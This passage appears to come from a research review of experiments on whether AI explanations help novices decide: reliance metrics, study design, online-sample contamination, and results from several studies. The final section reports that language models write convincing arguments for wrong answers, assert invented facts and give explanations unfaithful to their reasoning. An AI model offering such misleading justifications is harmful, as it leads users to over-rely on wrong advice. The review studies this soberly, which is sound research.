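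### The task, the right answers and the comparison groups

Novices have to be able to do the task, but not perfectly. If they get nearly everything right alone, no explanation can improve their score. If they are guessing, they don't know enough to check the AI's reasons. In either case, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the explanation method is useless. The four groups in the car experiment judged between 62% and 67% of prices correctly. Random guessing would have got about 50%, and always agreeing with the AI would have got 75%, so there was room to improve.

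The correct answers must come from a source other than the AI. Mishra and colleagues asked three independent car experts to judge each listing without seeing the AI's verdict or the website's own price rating. If the experts had seen the verdict, it might have influenced them. Participants would then have been marked right for agreeing with the AI in some cases where it was wrong, and any explanation that made them more compliant would have looked helpful. The experts' answers can still be wrong, since a reasonable price is partly a matter of opinion. Random mistakes in the answer key pull every group's score towards 50% and shrink the differences between groups.

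A full design has three groups: people who work alone, people who get AI advice without an explanation, and people who get the advice with an explanation. Comparing the first two groups measures the value of the advice, and comparing the last two measures what the explanation adds. The study of anaesthetists had no group that got advice without an explanation, so it could not separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. Mishra and colleagues included such a group but had nobody working alone. Their experiment can show whether adding an explanation to the advice helped, but not whether the advice itself did.

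Even with an AI-only arm, it may be unclear why an explanation changed people's decisions. Participants may follow an AI more often just because its answer has a paragraph under it. A placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but contains nothing useful about the case, can test this. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written for a different case. Its judges were language models, but the same method would work with human participants as long as the mismatch isn't obvious. If an explanation mentioned rust beneath a photograph of a spotless car, it would give participants a reason to doubt the AI and so wouldn't work as a placebo. Later experiments with fraud analysts also used placebo arms.

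*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes earlier work in which placebo explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI compared with no explanation. In a chess experiment reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who got real explanations solved puzzles significantly better than people who got placebos, but the two groups' satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly, so a study that measured only satisfaction would have missed the difference in performance.

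### How often the AI should be wrong

If the AI never makes a mistake, the best policy is to follow it every time, and an explanation that merely makes people credulous will raise their scores. The same problem remains, in a weaker form, whenever the AI is usually right. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *F*ᵣ the share of right recommendations that people follow, and *F*w the share of wrong ones that they follow. On a yes-or-no question:

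accuracy = q × Fᵣ + (1 − q) × (1 − Fw)

If an explanation makes people follow all advice more often, raising both rates by δ, accuracy changes by (2q − 1)δ. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, a 10-point rise in following adds 5 points to accuracy, even though people are no better at spotting mistakes. The same rise adds nothing if the AI is right half the time, and lowers accuracy if the AI is right less often than that.

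Something close to this happened with the cars. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the rate for wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%, though the second change was well within the range of chance. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the gain in accuracy would have been 1.2 points instead of 2.9. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against taking their result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

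Researchers can set the error rate by scripting the recommendations, as in the food experiment. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI. Mishra and colleagues instead used real verdicts from the language model GPT-5.1 and selected 64 listings so that it was wrong on 16 of them. This keeps the mistakes realistic but makes them artificially frequent. If the AI erred on 2% of cases, only about 28% of participants would see any mistake in 16 listings, and over-reliance would be almost impossible to measure. But frequent mistakes may make people warier than they would be with a better system.

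### First answers, feedback, training and pay

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered on their own first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. This shows whether the advice influenced them or they already agreed with it. In the car experiment, participants saw the advice from the start, so when someone agreed with a wrong verdict, we can't know whether the AI misled them or they would have made the same mistake alone. However, results from the two-step procedure may not carry over to a product that shows its advice immediately, because answering first makes people think about the case and may make them reluctant to change their minds.

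Feedback after each case lets participants learn how often the AI is wrong and what its mistakes look like. Without it, researchers may conclude that participants can't use an explanation when the participants never learned how reliable the AI was. Because participants who get feedback improve as they go, the order of the cases has to vary between participants. Otherwise a case that comes late will look easier than it is.

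Training participants first helps researchers avoid blaming the explanation for problems caused by a confusing screen. Mishra and colleagues gave participants a guided tutorial and then a comprehension check, and excluded 12 people who failed the check twice. Participants also had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. The groups who saw separate verdicts for photographs and technical details had to answer an additional question about them, so their check was slightly harder. With only 12 exclusions in total, this can hardly have affected the results, but in other experiments a strict check in only one group could remove its weakest members and make that group look better.

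Experiments differ most in how they pay participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 online experiments on decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, 8 didn't mention pay at all, and only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Some experiments paid a few cents per correct answer. One paid 5 cents for a correct answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Another paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% right, which gives people who are sure they will pass or fail little reason to try harder.

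Mishra and colleagues paid a flat fee, so their participants earned nothing extra by studying the explanations. If the explanations had made no difference, the cause could as easily have been low effort as bad explanations. Paying for accuracy doesn't fully solve this problem because, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out, the usual bonus rewards a correct final answer whether the participant worked it out or copied the AI. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone earns more by always copying an AI that is right 75% of the time. The experiment in that paper therefore tested a scheme that roughly doubles the reward for independent effort on cases where the AI has low confidence.

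The evidence on whether stakes change behaviour is limited. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, but the two experiments used different tasks and sums.

### What to measure

To illustrate the main measures, suppose one group answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions in two steps, with an AI that is right on 750 of them.

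| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 480 | 470 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 270 | 130 | 140 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 130 | 10 | 120 |

- **Accuracy** = right final answers / all cases = 690/1,000 = 69%.
- **Over-reliance** = cases in which people followed wrong advice / cases with wrong advice = (40 + 120)/250 = 64%.
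- **Under-reliance** = cases in which people rejected right advice / cases with right advice = (10 + 140)/750 = 20%.
- **Switching** = cases in which people changed to the AI's answer / cases in which they first disagreed with it = (130 + 40)/(270 + 120) = 44%.

People went from 60% right to 69% right with the AI's help. But the AI alone got 75%, so there was no complementary performance.

The 64% over-reliance rate counts 160 cases, but in 120 of them the participant had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only 40 cases. Some researchers therefore count only cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI. One formula in the review by Raees and Papangelis would divide the 40 reversals by all 390 disagreements, which puts over-reliance at 10%. Two papers could thus report 64% and 10% for identical behaviour,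 so a reader comparing over-reliance across papers has to check the denominators first.

Splitting the switching rate by whether the AI was right is also useful, because the gap between the two rates shows how well people distinguish good advice from bad. Here people switched in 130 of 270 disagreements (48%) when the advice was right and in 40 of 120 (33%) when it was wrong. Researchers call the rate for right advice *relative AI reliance*. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people kept a right answer against wrong advice, here 80 of 120 (67%).

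An explanation can improve one kind of reliance and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they showed only features. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. These intervals are very wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but measuring only one kind of reliance would have been misleading.

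Time is usually the median number of seconds per decision, since one participant who leaves to answer the door can distort an average. It needs the accuracy figures beside it, because a slow answer may come from careful reading or from confusion. For confidence, researchers can ask how likely each answer is to be right, then subtract accuracy from the average reply:

overconfidence = average stated probability of being right − accuracy

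If the group in the table had been 80% sure on average, it would have been overconfident by 11 points. An explanation that raises confidence without raising accuracy makes that overconfidence worse.

### Why 960 answers are not 960 people

Sixty people who each judge 16 cars produce 960 answers, but those answers contain less information than single answers from 960 different people, because someone who knows a lot about cars will tend to be right repeatedly. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, and each person gives *m* answers, the variance of the group's average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 16 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.5, so the 960 answers are worth about 384 independent ones. Researchers who ignore this correlation will report differences as significant far too often.

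The simplest remedy is to reduce each person to one score and compare the scores. Mishra and colleagues did this as a check. Their main analysis used a mixed model, which keeps every answer but gives each person and each case its own adjustment. In a simplified form, with *p* as the probability that person *i* judges car *j* correctly:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁Eᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. *E*ᵢ is 1 if the person saw explanations and 0 if not, so β₁ is the effect of explanations. The term *u*ᵢ is higher for people who are good at the task, and *v*ⱼ is higher for cars that are easy to judge. The model treats each term as a random draw from its own bell curve and estimates each curve's width. Including these terms keeps the model from treating answers from the same person, or about the same car, as independent evidence.

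In the full model, β₁ was 0.145, so explanations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33). The odds varied far more between cars than between people. The adjustments for people had almost no spread, while those for cars had a standard deviation of 0.93, so the odds of a right answer were about 2.5 times as high for a car one standard deviation easier than another.

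Only 16 of the 64 listings had wrong advice, so all the experiment's evidence about over-reliance comes from those 16 cars, however many people judged them. The statistical model assumes that explanations help equally with every car. Researchers can relax this assumption by letting β₁ vary from car to car, which usually widens the confidence interval.

### Getting honest data from an online sample

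Random assignment can fail in online experiments. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021), in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, note that researchers often post each version of an experiment as a separate task. Workers can then choose the version they prefer, so the groups may differ before anyone has made a decision. The same person may also take part twice. Researchers can prevent most of this with a single entry page that assigns people at random and a list of earlier participants to turn away.

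Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on a particular line, are meant to catch people who click without reading. Researchers should decide whom to exclude and why before they see the data, since otherwise they can keep adjusting the rules until the result looks good. Preregistration puts those rules on record, along with the hypotheses, the sample size and the analysis. Mishra and colleagues preregistered their one-sided tests, so they did not choose them after finding that a two-sided test was borderline.

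Researchers developed these precautions when their main worry was carelessness. Participants can now ask a chatbot for answers, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that AI agents can pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Estimates of how often participants use AI vary enormously, partly because studies measure different things.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, the recruitment website that Mishra and colleagues also used. 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the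 assisted submissions. The 1% figure omits other chatbots, which most participants also used, so the true rate could be higher, though it could be lower among people who rarely use ChatGPT.

Studies that ask for written answers find more AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 people on Prolific in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they probably hadn't composed themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms and flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in long answers, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are rough because each group had about 50 people, but sampling error doesn't explain a gap that large.

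Fully automated participants seem to be less common, though the sources conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the lead author works for Prolific, so the company had an interest in the result. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may be careless humans, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. Both studies found large differences between platforms, and avoiding Mechanical Turk looks like the easiest improvement.

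Hidden AI use is a particular problem in experiments on AI advice, because a participant who shows the photographs of a car to a chatbot has a second adviser that the researchers don't know about. In the group that is supposed to work alone, this raises baseline performance and makes the official AI look less useful. In the other groups, people who rely on the chatbot may ignore the explanation, which weakens its measured effect. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* estimates that undetected use at the level it found can shrink effects by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. The sample-size formula gives a similar result, with an effect 10% smaller requiring about 23% more people.

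Such assistance is also harder to detect when participants make yes-or-no decisions, because there is no pasted paragraph to find. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Completion time doesn't help much either, because the people Xu and Malkin suspected took, if anything, longer than the rest. Comprehension checks were somewhat more useful. Only 67% of the suspected users passed, compared with 91% of the others, probably because the suspected users clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

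Asking people not to use AI may work. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who received that request for AI use, but they had flagged only 4 of 50 without it, so the difference could be chance. Some of the researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) worry that a warning may give people the idea of using AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of the answers were then irrelevant or just a word like "yes". Participants also face little financial deterrent. In studies that explicitly banned AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions for which a payment decision had been made, and the researchers had paid for all of them.

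## Novices deciding with explained predictions

The early experiments tested the common expectation that people who can see how a model works should follow it when it is right and catch it when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both parts of this expectation using apartment prices, in four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk.

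### Apartment prices and the surplus bathrooms

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw the weights, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, which together explain a prediction completely, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, independently of whether participants saw the weights. The researchers built the two versions so that their rounded predictions matched on nearly every apartment, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

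The first experiment had 1,250 people in five groups, one of which had no model. Everyone practised on 10 apartments and learned their true prices, then estimated the prices of 12 more. The four groups with a model also had to guess what it would predict for each apartment before they saw its prediction, so the experiment included a simulation task alongside the real decision.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5). Staying closer would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate, because the model was more accurate on these than the average participant in every group. All four groups with a model made more accurate estimates than the group without one. Of those four, only the group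 that saw the eight-feature model with visible weights stood out, with the least accurate estimates.

The last two apartments were a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced both far too high. People who saw the weights corrected the three-bathroom prediction less than people who didn't (p = .003). Their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment were also further from its actual sale price. A second experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average gave much the same results.

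In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates. Those who saw the weights no longer did worse on the odd apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had kept people from noticing the strange floor plans, and that pricing the apartments first had made them look. They tested this on another 800 people by adding a warning, in red, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning (p < .001 for both unusual apartments), but the difference was not significant for either apartment when the warning appeared.

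This is good evidence that an explanation can distract people, since the effect appeared three times and mostly went away when the researchers removed its suspected cause. It is weaker evidence about catching mistakes in general, because each experiment used only two unusual apartments and the model was wrong about all of them for the same reason. Visible weights might have helped people catch a different fault, such as a plainly absurd weight.

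### Fake hotel reviews

The experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) seemed to support the original expectation. Participants read reviews of Chicago hotels and decided whether each was a genuine review from TripAdvisor or one invented by a paid worker. The AI was a simple classifier that gave each word a weight, and it classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

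| What participants saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap to the bare verdict produced a large gain of 10.6 points. But adding a single sentence about the AI's accuracy did slightly better, without giving any reason for the verdict. Heatmaps that highlighted random words also made people follow the AI significantly more often than the verdict alone did. People even followed the AI more when the researchers falsely told them it was only 50% accurate than when the researchers said nothing about its accuracy.

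By a rough calculation, the heatmap group needed little judgement to reach its score. Its members followed the AI on 78.7% of the reviews. Someone who followed it equally often but at random would be right in 0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 = 71.2% of cases, and the group scored 72.5%. The group followed the AI's correct verdicts somewhat more often than its wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

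People followed 78.7% of verdicts with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one (p < .001). Lai and Tan think this is because people got useful information from the highlighted words. Another possible explanation is that sensible-looking highlights are more convincing than silly ones, whether or not the verdict is right.

### Reoffending and income

By 2021, experiments had found that explanations improved decisions about meals and hotel reviews, but not about apartment prices, loans or incomes. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues noticed in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) that the successful experiments had used simple two-way choices, while most of the others had asked for estimates on a scale or let people revise a first answer. So they tested a simple two-way choice with the kind of data on which explanations had failed.

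Half of the 300 participants predicted whether criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend within two years. The other half predicted from census records whether a person's income was above a threshold. Within each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an "anchor". An anchor is a rule listing a few features of the case that determine the AI's prediction regardless of the other features. Each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

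On the census task, the AI was right about 84% of the time. People did better with its prediction (p < .01), or with the prediction and the anchor (p < .001), than they did alone. The two groups with AI help did not differ significantly (p = .28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they might have concluded that explained AI improves decisions. On the reoffending task, the AI was right only 69% of the time, people working alone were right 63.7% of the time, and neither form of help made a significant difference.

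Of the 200 people who had an AI, 14 were more accurate than the AI they used. Ten of them had seen only its predictions and four had also seen anchors, so there was no sign that explanations helped people outperform the AI.

The researchers say that low statistical power doesn't account for the missing benefit, but that is true only of fairly large benefits. With 50 people per group and the spread of scores among people judging defendants alone, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points but would usually have missed a gain of 2 or 3. The experiment does rule out the idea that simple choices are enough to make explanations work as well as they seemed to in the hotel-review study. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that the material may also have to be intuitive, as photographs of food are.

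### Matching the AI to the people

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked again at the earlier successes and noticed something awkward. In all of them the AI was better than the people it was helping, and it would have done better still without them. Some of the figures they collected are:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
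| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Fat content of meals | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| House prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

(The 74.6% for hotel reviews comes from the group that heard how accurate the AI was. The heatmap group's 72.5% leads to the same conclusion.)

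People could make such gains just by following advice more often when the AI is usually right, as it was with the used cars. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI would have been right in about 86% of disagreements if its mistakes were independent of people's. But when a person and an AI are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in exactly half of their disagreements, so deferring to the AI more often helps only if people choose the right cases.

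Bansal and colleagues created this second situation by measuring how well people did alone and then selecting cases on which the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a written argument for an LSAT question. Some explanations covered only the AI's top answer, others also covered the runner-up, and an adaptive version added the runner-up only when the AI was unsure. Human experts produced another set of explanations.

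Every group with AI help achieved complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the studies in the table had achieved this. But people who saw explanations did not do significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence figure. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

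Earlier studies had mostly asked whether people did better with an explained AI than without one. People did in this experiment, but the explanation wasn't the reason, since the comparison group, which saw the AI's answer and a confidence figure, also achieved complementary performance. The more useful question was what the explanation added to the answer. This comparison was demanding because people can already use a confidence figure to judge when to be careful, and an explanation might look better beside a bare answer. But confidence is easy to display, so a developer choosing between the two would want this comparison.

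Similar human and AI accuracy probably wasn't the only reason for the complementary performance. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) note that nobody had defined how close the two must be to count as comparable. They also distinguish tasks in which people in effect define the right answer, such as judging the tone of a review, from tasks in which outside events settle it, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In the second kind, an AI may rely on patterns that people can't recognise even when it points them out.

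In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues varied how closely the cases resembled the AI's training data, for example by training it on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. People using the AI did worse than the AI alone when the cases were similar to the training data, but when the cases differed, they were occasionally slightly better at predicting reoffending. The researchers also let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. These participants were more likely to call the AI's help useful, but they made no better decisions and were more likely to fixate on age and race.

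### Why the hotel and sentiment results differ

Guo and colleagues applied their decision-theoretic framework to data from the hotel-review and sentiment experiments. They first calculated each explanation's behavioural value, which is how much adding it to the AI's help changed accuracy.

| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, heatmap | 10 (7 to 13) |
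| Hotel reviews, similar reviews | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Hotel reviews, random heatmap | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews, four kinds of explanation | between 0 and 1 |
| Beer reviews, four kinds of explanation | between −2 and 0 |

Only one beer explanation, which highlighted words for both answers, had an interval entirely below zero (−3 to −1). In the pilot study, Bansal and colleagues had thought this version might discourage over-reliance because it reminded people of the alternative.

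The re-analysis then measured how much information people's decisions were missing. In the hotel task, an ideal reasoner who saw only the decisions people made with the AI's verdict would do about 10 points better than guessing. That is roughly a fifth of the possible improvement, so people had left most of the available information unused. On their own, the heatmaps and similar reviews contained 26% to 39% of the missing information. In the sentiment tasks, people's answers already contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could have gained from the explanations. The one exception was highlighting words for the AI's preferred answer on book reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that a pilot study without explanations would have predicted the disappointing result.

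This accounts well for the sentiment tasks, since people reading a beer review don't need an explanation to see that "disappointing" is negative. It is less convincing for the hotel task, where a random heatmap raised accuracy by 7 points and the real one by 10. Highlighting ten random words can hardly have helped people judge whether a review was fake. People who saw the verdict scored 62% but could have scored 87% by copying it, so they could have gained 25 points just by following it every time. The framework measures how much people could gain, but a large potential gain doesn't show that they would achieve it by understanding the explanation.

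The re-analysis also covers only two experiments, whose results were already known, and the team had to reconstruct the hotel explanations from the original instructions. Predicting the result of a new experiment before running it would be a better test of the method.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the sentiment and LSAT experiment, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

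Their main example is a maze. The AI predicts whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and if it predicts that there is, it draws the route. Finding a route may take a long search, but checking one only requires following the line and looking for walls. The same is true of a large class of problems that computer scientists call NP, in which a proposed solution is quick to check but may be very slow to find. The drawing can only confirm that a route exists. If the drawn route runs through a wall, there may still be another one.

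Easy checking can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose an AI is right with probability *q*, a person working alone is right with probability *h*, and the explanation always lets the person tell whether the AI is right. The person accepts right answers and solves the other cases unaided, so together they are right with probability:

q + (1 − q) × h

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time at sorting images into 1,000 categories. Someone who gets 80% right alone would reach 82% with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who gets 50% right alone would reach 55%. If the AI were also right 80% of the time, the first person would reach 96% with its help. The formula assumes that people are equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, which is optimistic if both find the same cases hard.

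Small changes to a task can remove the benefit. Drawing one route doesn't show which of three exits has the shortest route, though drawing the shortest route to each exit would. Highlighted text has the same limitation. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source naming Ulm settles where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

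Feature attribution can still reveal a blunder, such as when a program for diagnosing lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, for two reasons. An AI often makes a mistake for a reason that sounds plausible. And when the reason is bad, the answer may still be right, so the person has to solve the case from scratch.

To support the rule, Fok and Weld classified 29 combinations of study and task. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 didn't show it, and three showed it even without explanations. Fok and Weld made these judgments when the results were already available, which makes the apparently perfect fit less convincing. Complementary performance is also a strict criterion. The hotel-review heatmap counts as a failure because people stayed below the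 AI's 87%, even though they gained 10 points.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without revealing the right answer. A note that the AI is unreliable doesn't help people verify its answer, but it may prompt them to use what they know themselves. Similarly, the warning about bathrooms in the apartment experiments helped people notice a detail they had missed, without telling them the correct price. Verification therefore isn't the only way to help someone decide. It remains unclear whether other kinds of help often make people more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone, which is the subject of Fok and Weld's narrower claim.

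### What checking costs and what it pays

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues use a cost-benefit model from behavioural economics to explain over-reliance. A person can accept the AI's answer without thinking, do the task alone, or check the answer, perhaps with the help of the explanation. People choose by weighing the effort of engaging with the task against what they stand to gain. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes engaging with the task take less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that earlier studies found no benefit because their explanations took as much work to use as the task itself.

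The payments in these experiments make that plausible. Lai and Tan paid 5 cents per review, plus a 2-cent bonus for a right answer. Raising the chance of being right from 62% to 72% was therefore worth a fifth of a cent per review. If that took ten extra seconds, the additional work paid about 72 cents an hour. In the apartment experiments and on the reoffending and income tasks, participants got a flat fee, so careful checking earned them nothing extra. Some people work hard anyway, out of interest or pride, but an experimenter can't count on it.

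The two accounts agree about mazes, where a drawn route makes checking possible and easy. They also agree about anchors, because nobody can tell whether a defendant will reoffend from the features that fixed the AI's prediction, however long they study them. They disagree about the effect of higher pay. On the effort account, better pay should make people engage more and accept fewer wrong answers, even when the explanation is laborious. On the verifiability account, better pay can't help much if the explanation contains nothing that settles the question. The experiments on apartments, hotel reviews, defendants and incomes don't show which account is right, because researchers paid all the groups within each experiment by the same rule.

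The apartment experiments fit the effort account somewhat better. All eight features were always visible, so people could have spotted the surplus bathrooms on any version of the screen. They did so more often when a warning or an earlier estimate of their own had already made them look. The hotel review results fit neither account well. Both accounts describe how people come to check advice, but most of the gain with the hotel reviews could have come from people simply following more of it.

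### Separating the answer from its explanation

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a staged design to separate the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. At each stage they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

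| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by almost 13 points. Adding the explanation did not improve accuracy further (p = .960), but it made participants more confident (p = .010), which the answer alone had not done.

The sample was only 27 master's students in science and technology, and the researchers advise caution about the null results. The figures also combine two different kinds of explanation. In one block of puzzles, a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the answer and a few lines of reasoning. In the other, a specialised image network gave the answer, and a heatmap showed which parts of the picture most affected its score. Averaging the two could hide a benefit from one of them. Because everyone saw an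 explanation at the third stage, some of the rise in confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle again.

A second experiment avoided the last problem by giving each form of help to a separate group of 20 students. The researchers chose ten hard puzzles for each condition so that the AI was right on six. People without AI help got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. This is strong evidence that most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answer, but weak evidence that the explanations were useless, because groups of 20 can reliably reveal only very large effects.

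Participants earned 10 shekels for each right answer, far more than 2 cents, and the explanations still brought no detectable gain. This suggests that low reward isn't the only reason explanations can fail to help. Both accounts fit the result if the explanations didn't make answers easier to check. Someone looking at a heatmap of a puzzle still has to work out the pattern to know whether the answer is right.

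Cohen and colleagues then gave LSAT questions to 80 students, again with 20 per group and an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have got by always copying it. With an explanation written by a language model, students got 72.5%, better than the AI alone. With explanations by human experts, taken from the materials of Bansal and colleagues, they got 55.5%. Compared with students who saw only the answer, those who saw the language model's explanations agreed more often with the AI's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and more often replaced its wrong answers with right ones (47.5% against 27.5%).

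The second of those improvements comes from only four questions, so it may not carry over to others. It is still a problem for how Fok and Weld sorted the earlier studies, because they classed written arguments for LSAT answers as explanations that don't allow verification. They do say that ease of checking is a matter of degree and varies with the explanation and the person. That is sensible, but the rule can then fit almost any result unless researchers measure ease of checking beforehand. They could, for instance, show proposed answers to a separate group of people, with and without the explanation, and record how quickly and accurately those people tell right answers from wrong ones.

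## Novices deciding with explanations written by language models

Heatmaps and anchors can only point to parts of the case being decided, but a language model explains its answer in ordinary prose, which can contain anything, including an argument for a wrong answer. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) produced explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. The replies resembled those it gave to ordinary questions.

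An explanation written by a language model can be based on an invented fact, whereas even a misleading heatmap highlights words that are actually in the text. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT defend the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, and it wrote that he does. When they had it refute the same claim, it correctly wrote that he ranks fifth.

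A language model's explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model's process from its plausibility to readers and its usefulness for their purposes, and notes that readable, persuasive text can be unfaithful. Many readers don't make this distinction. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed. Unfaithfulness may matter little for a single decision, as Fok and Weld argue, but someone who mistakes a tidy argument for a record of the model's process may conclude that the model worked carefully.

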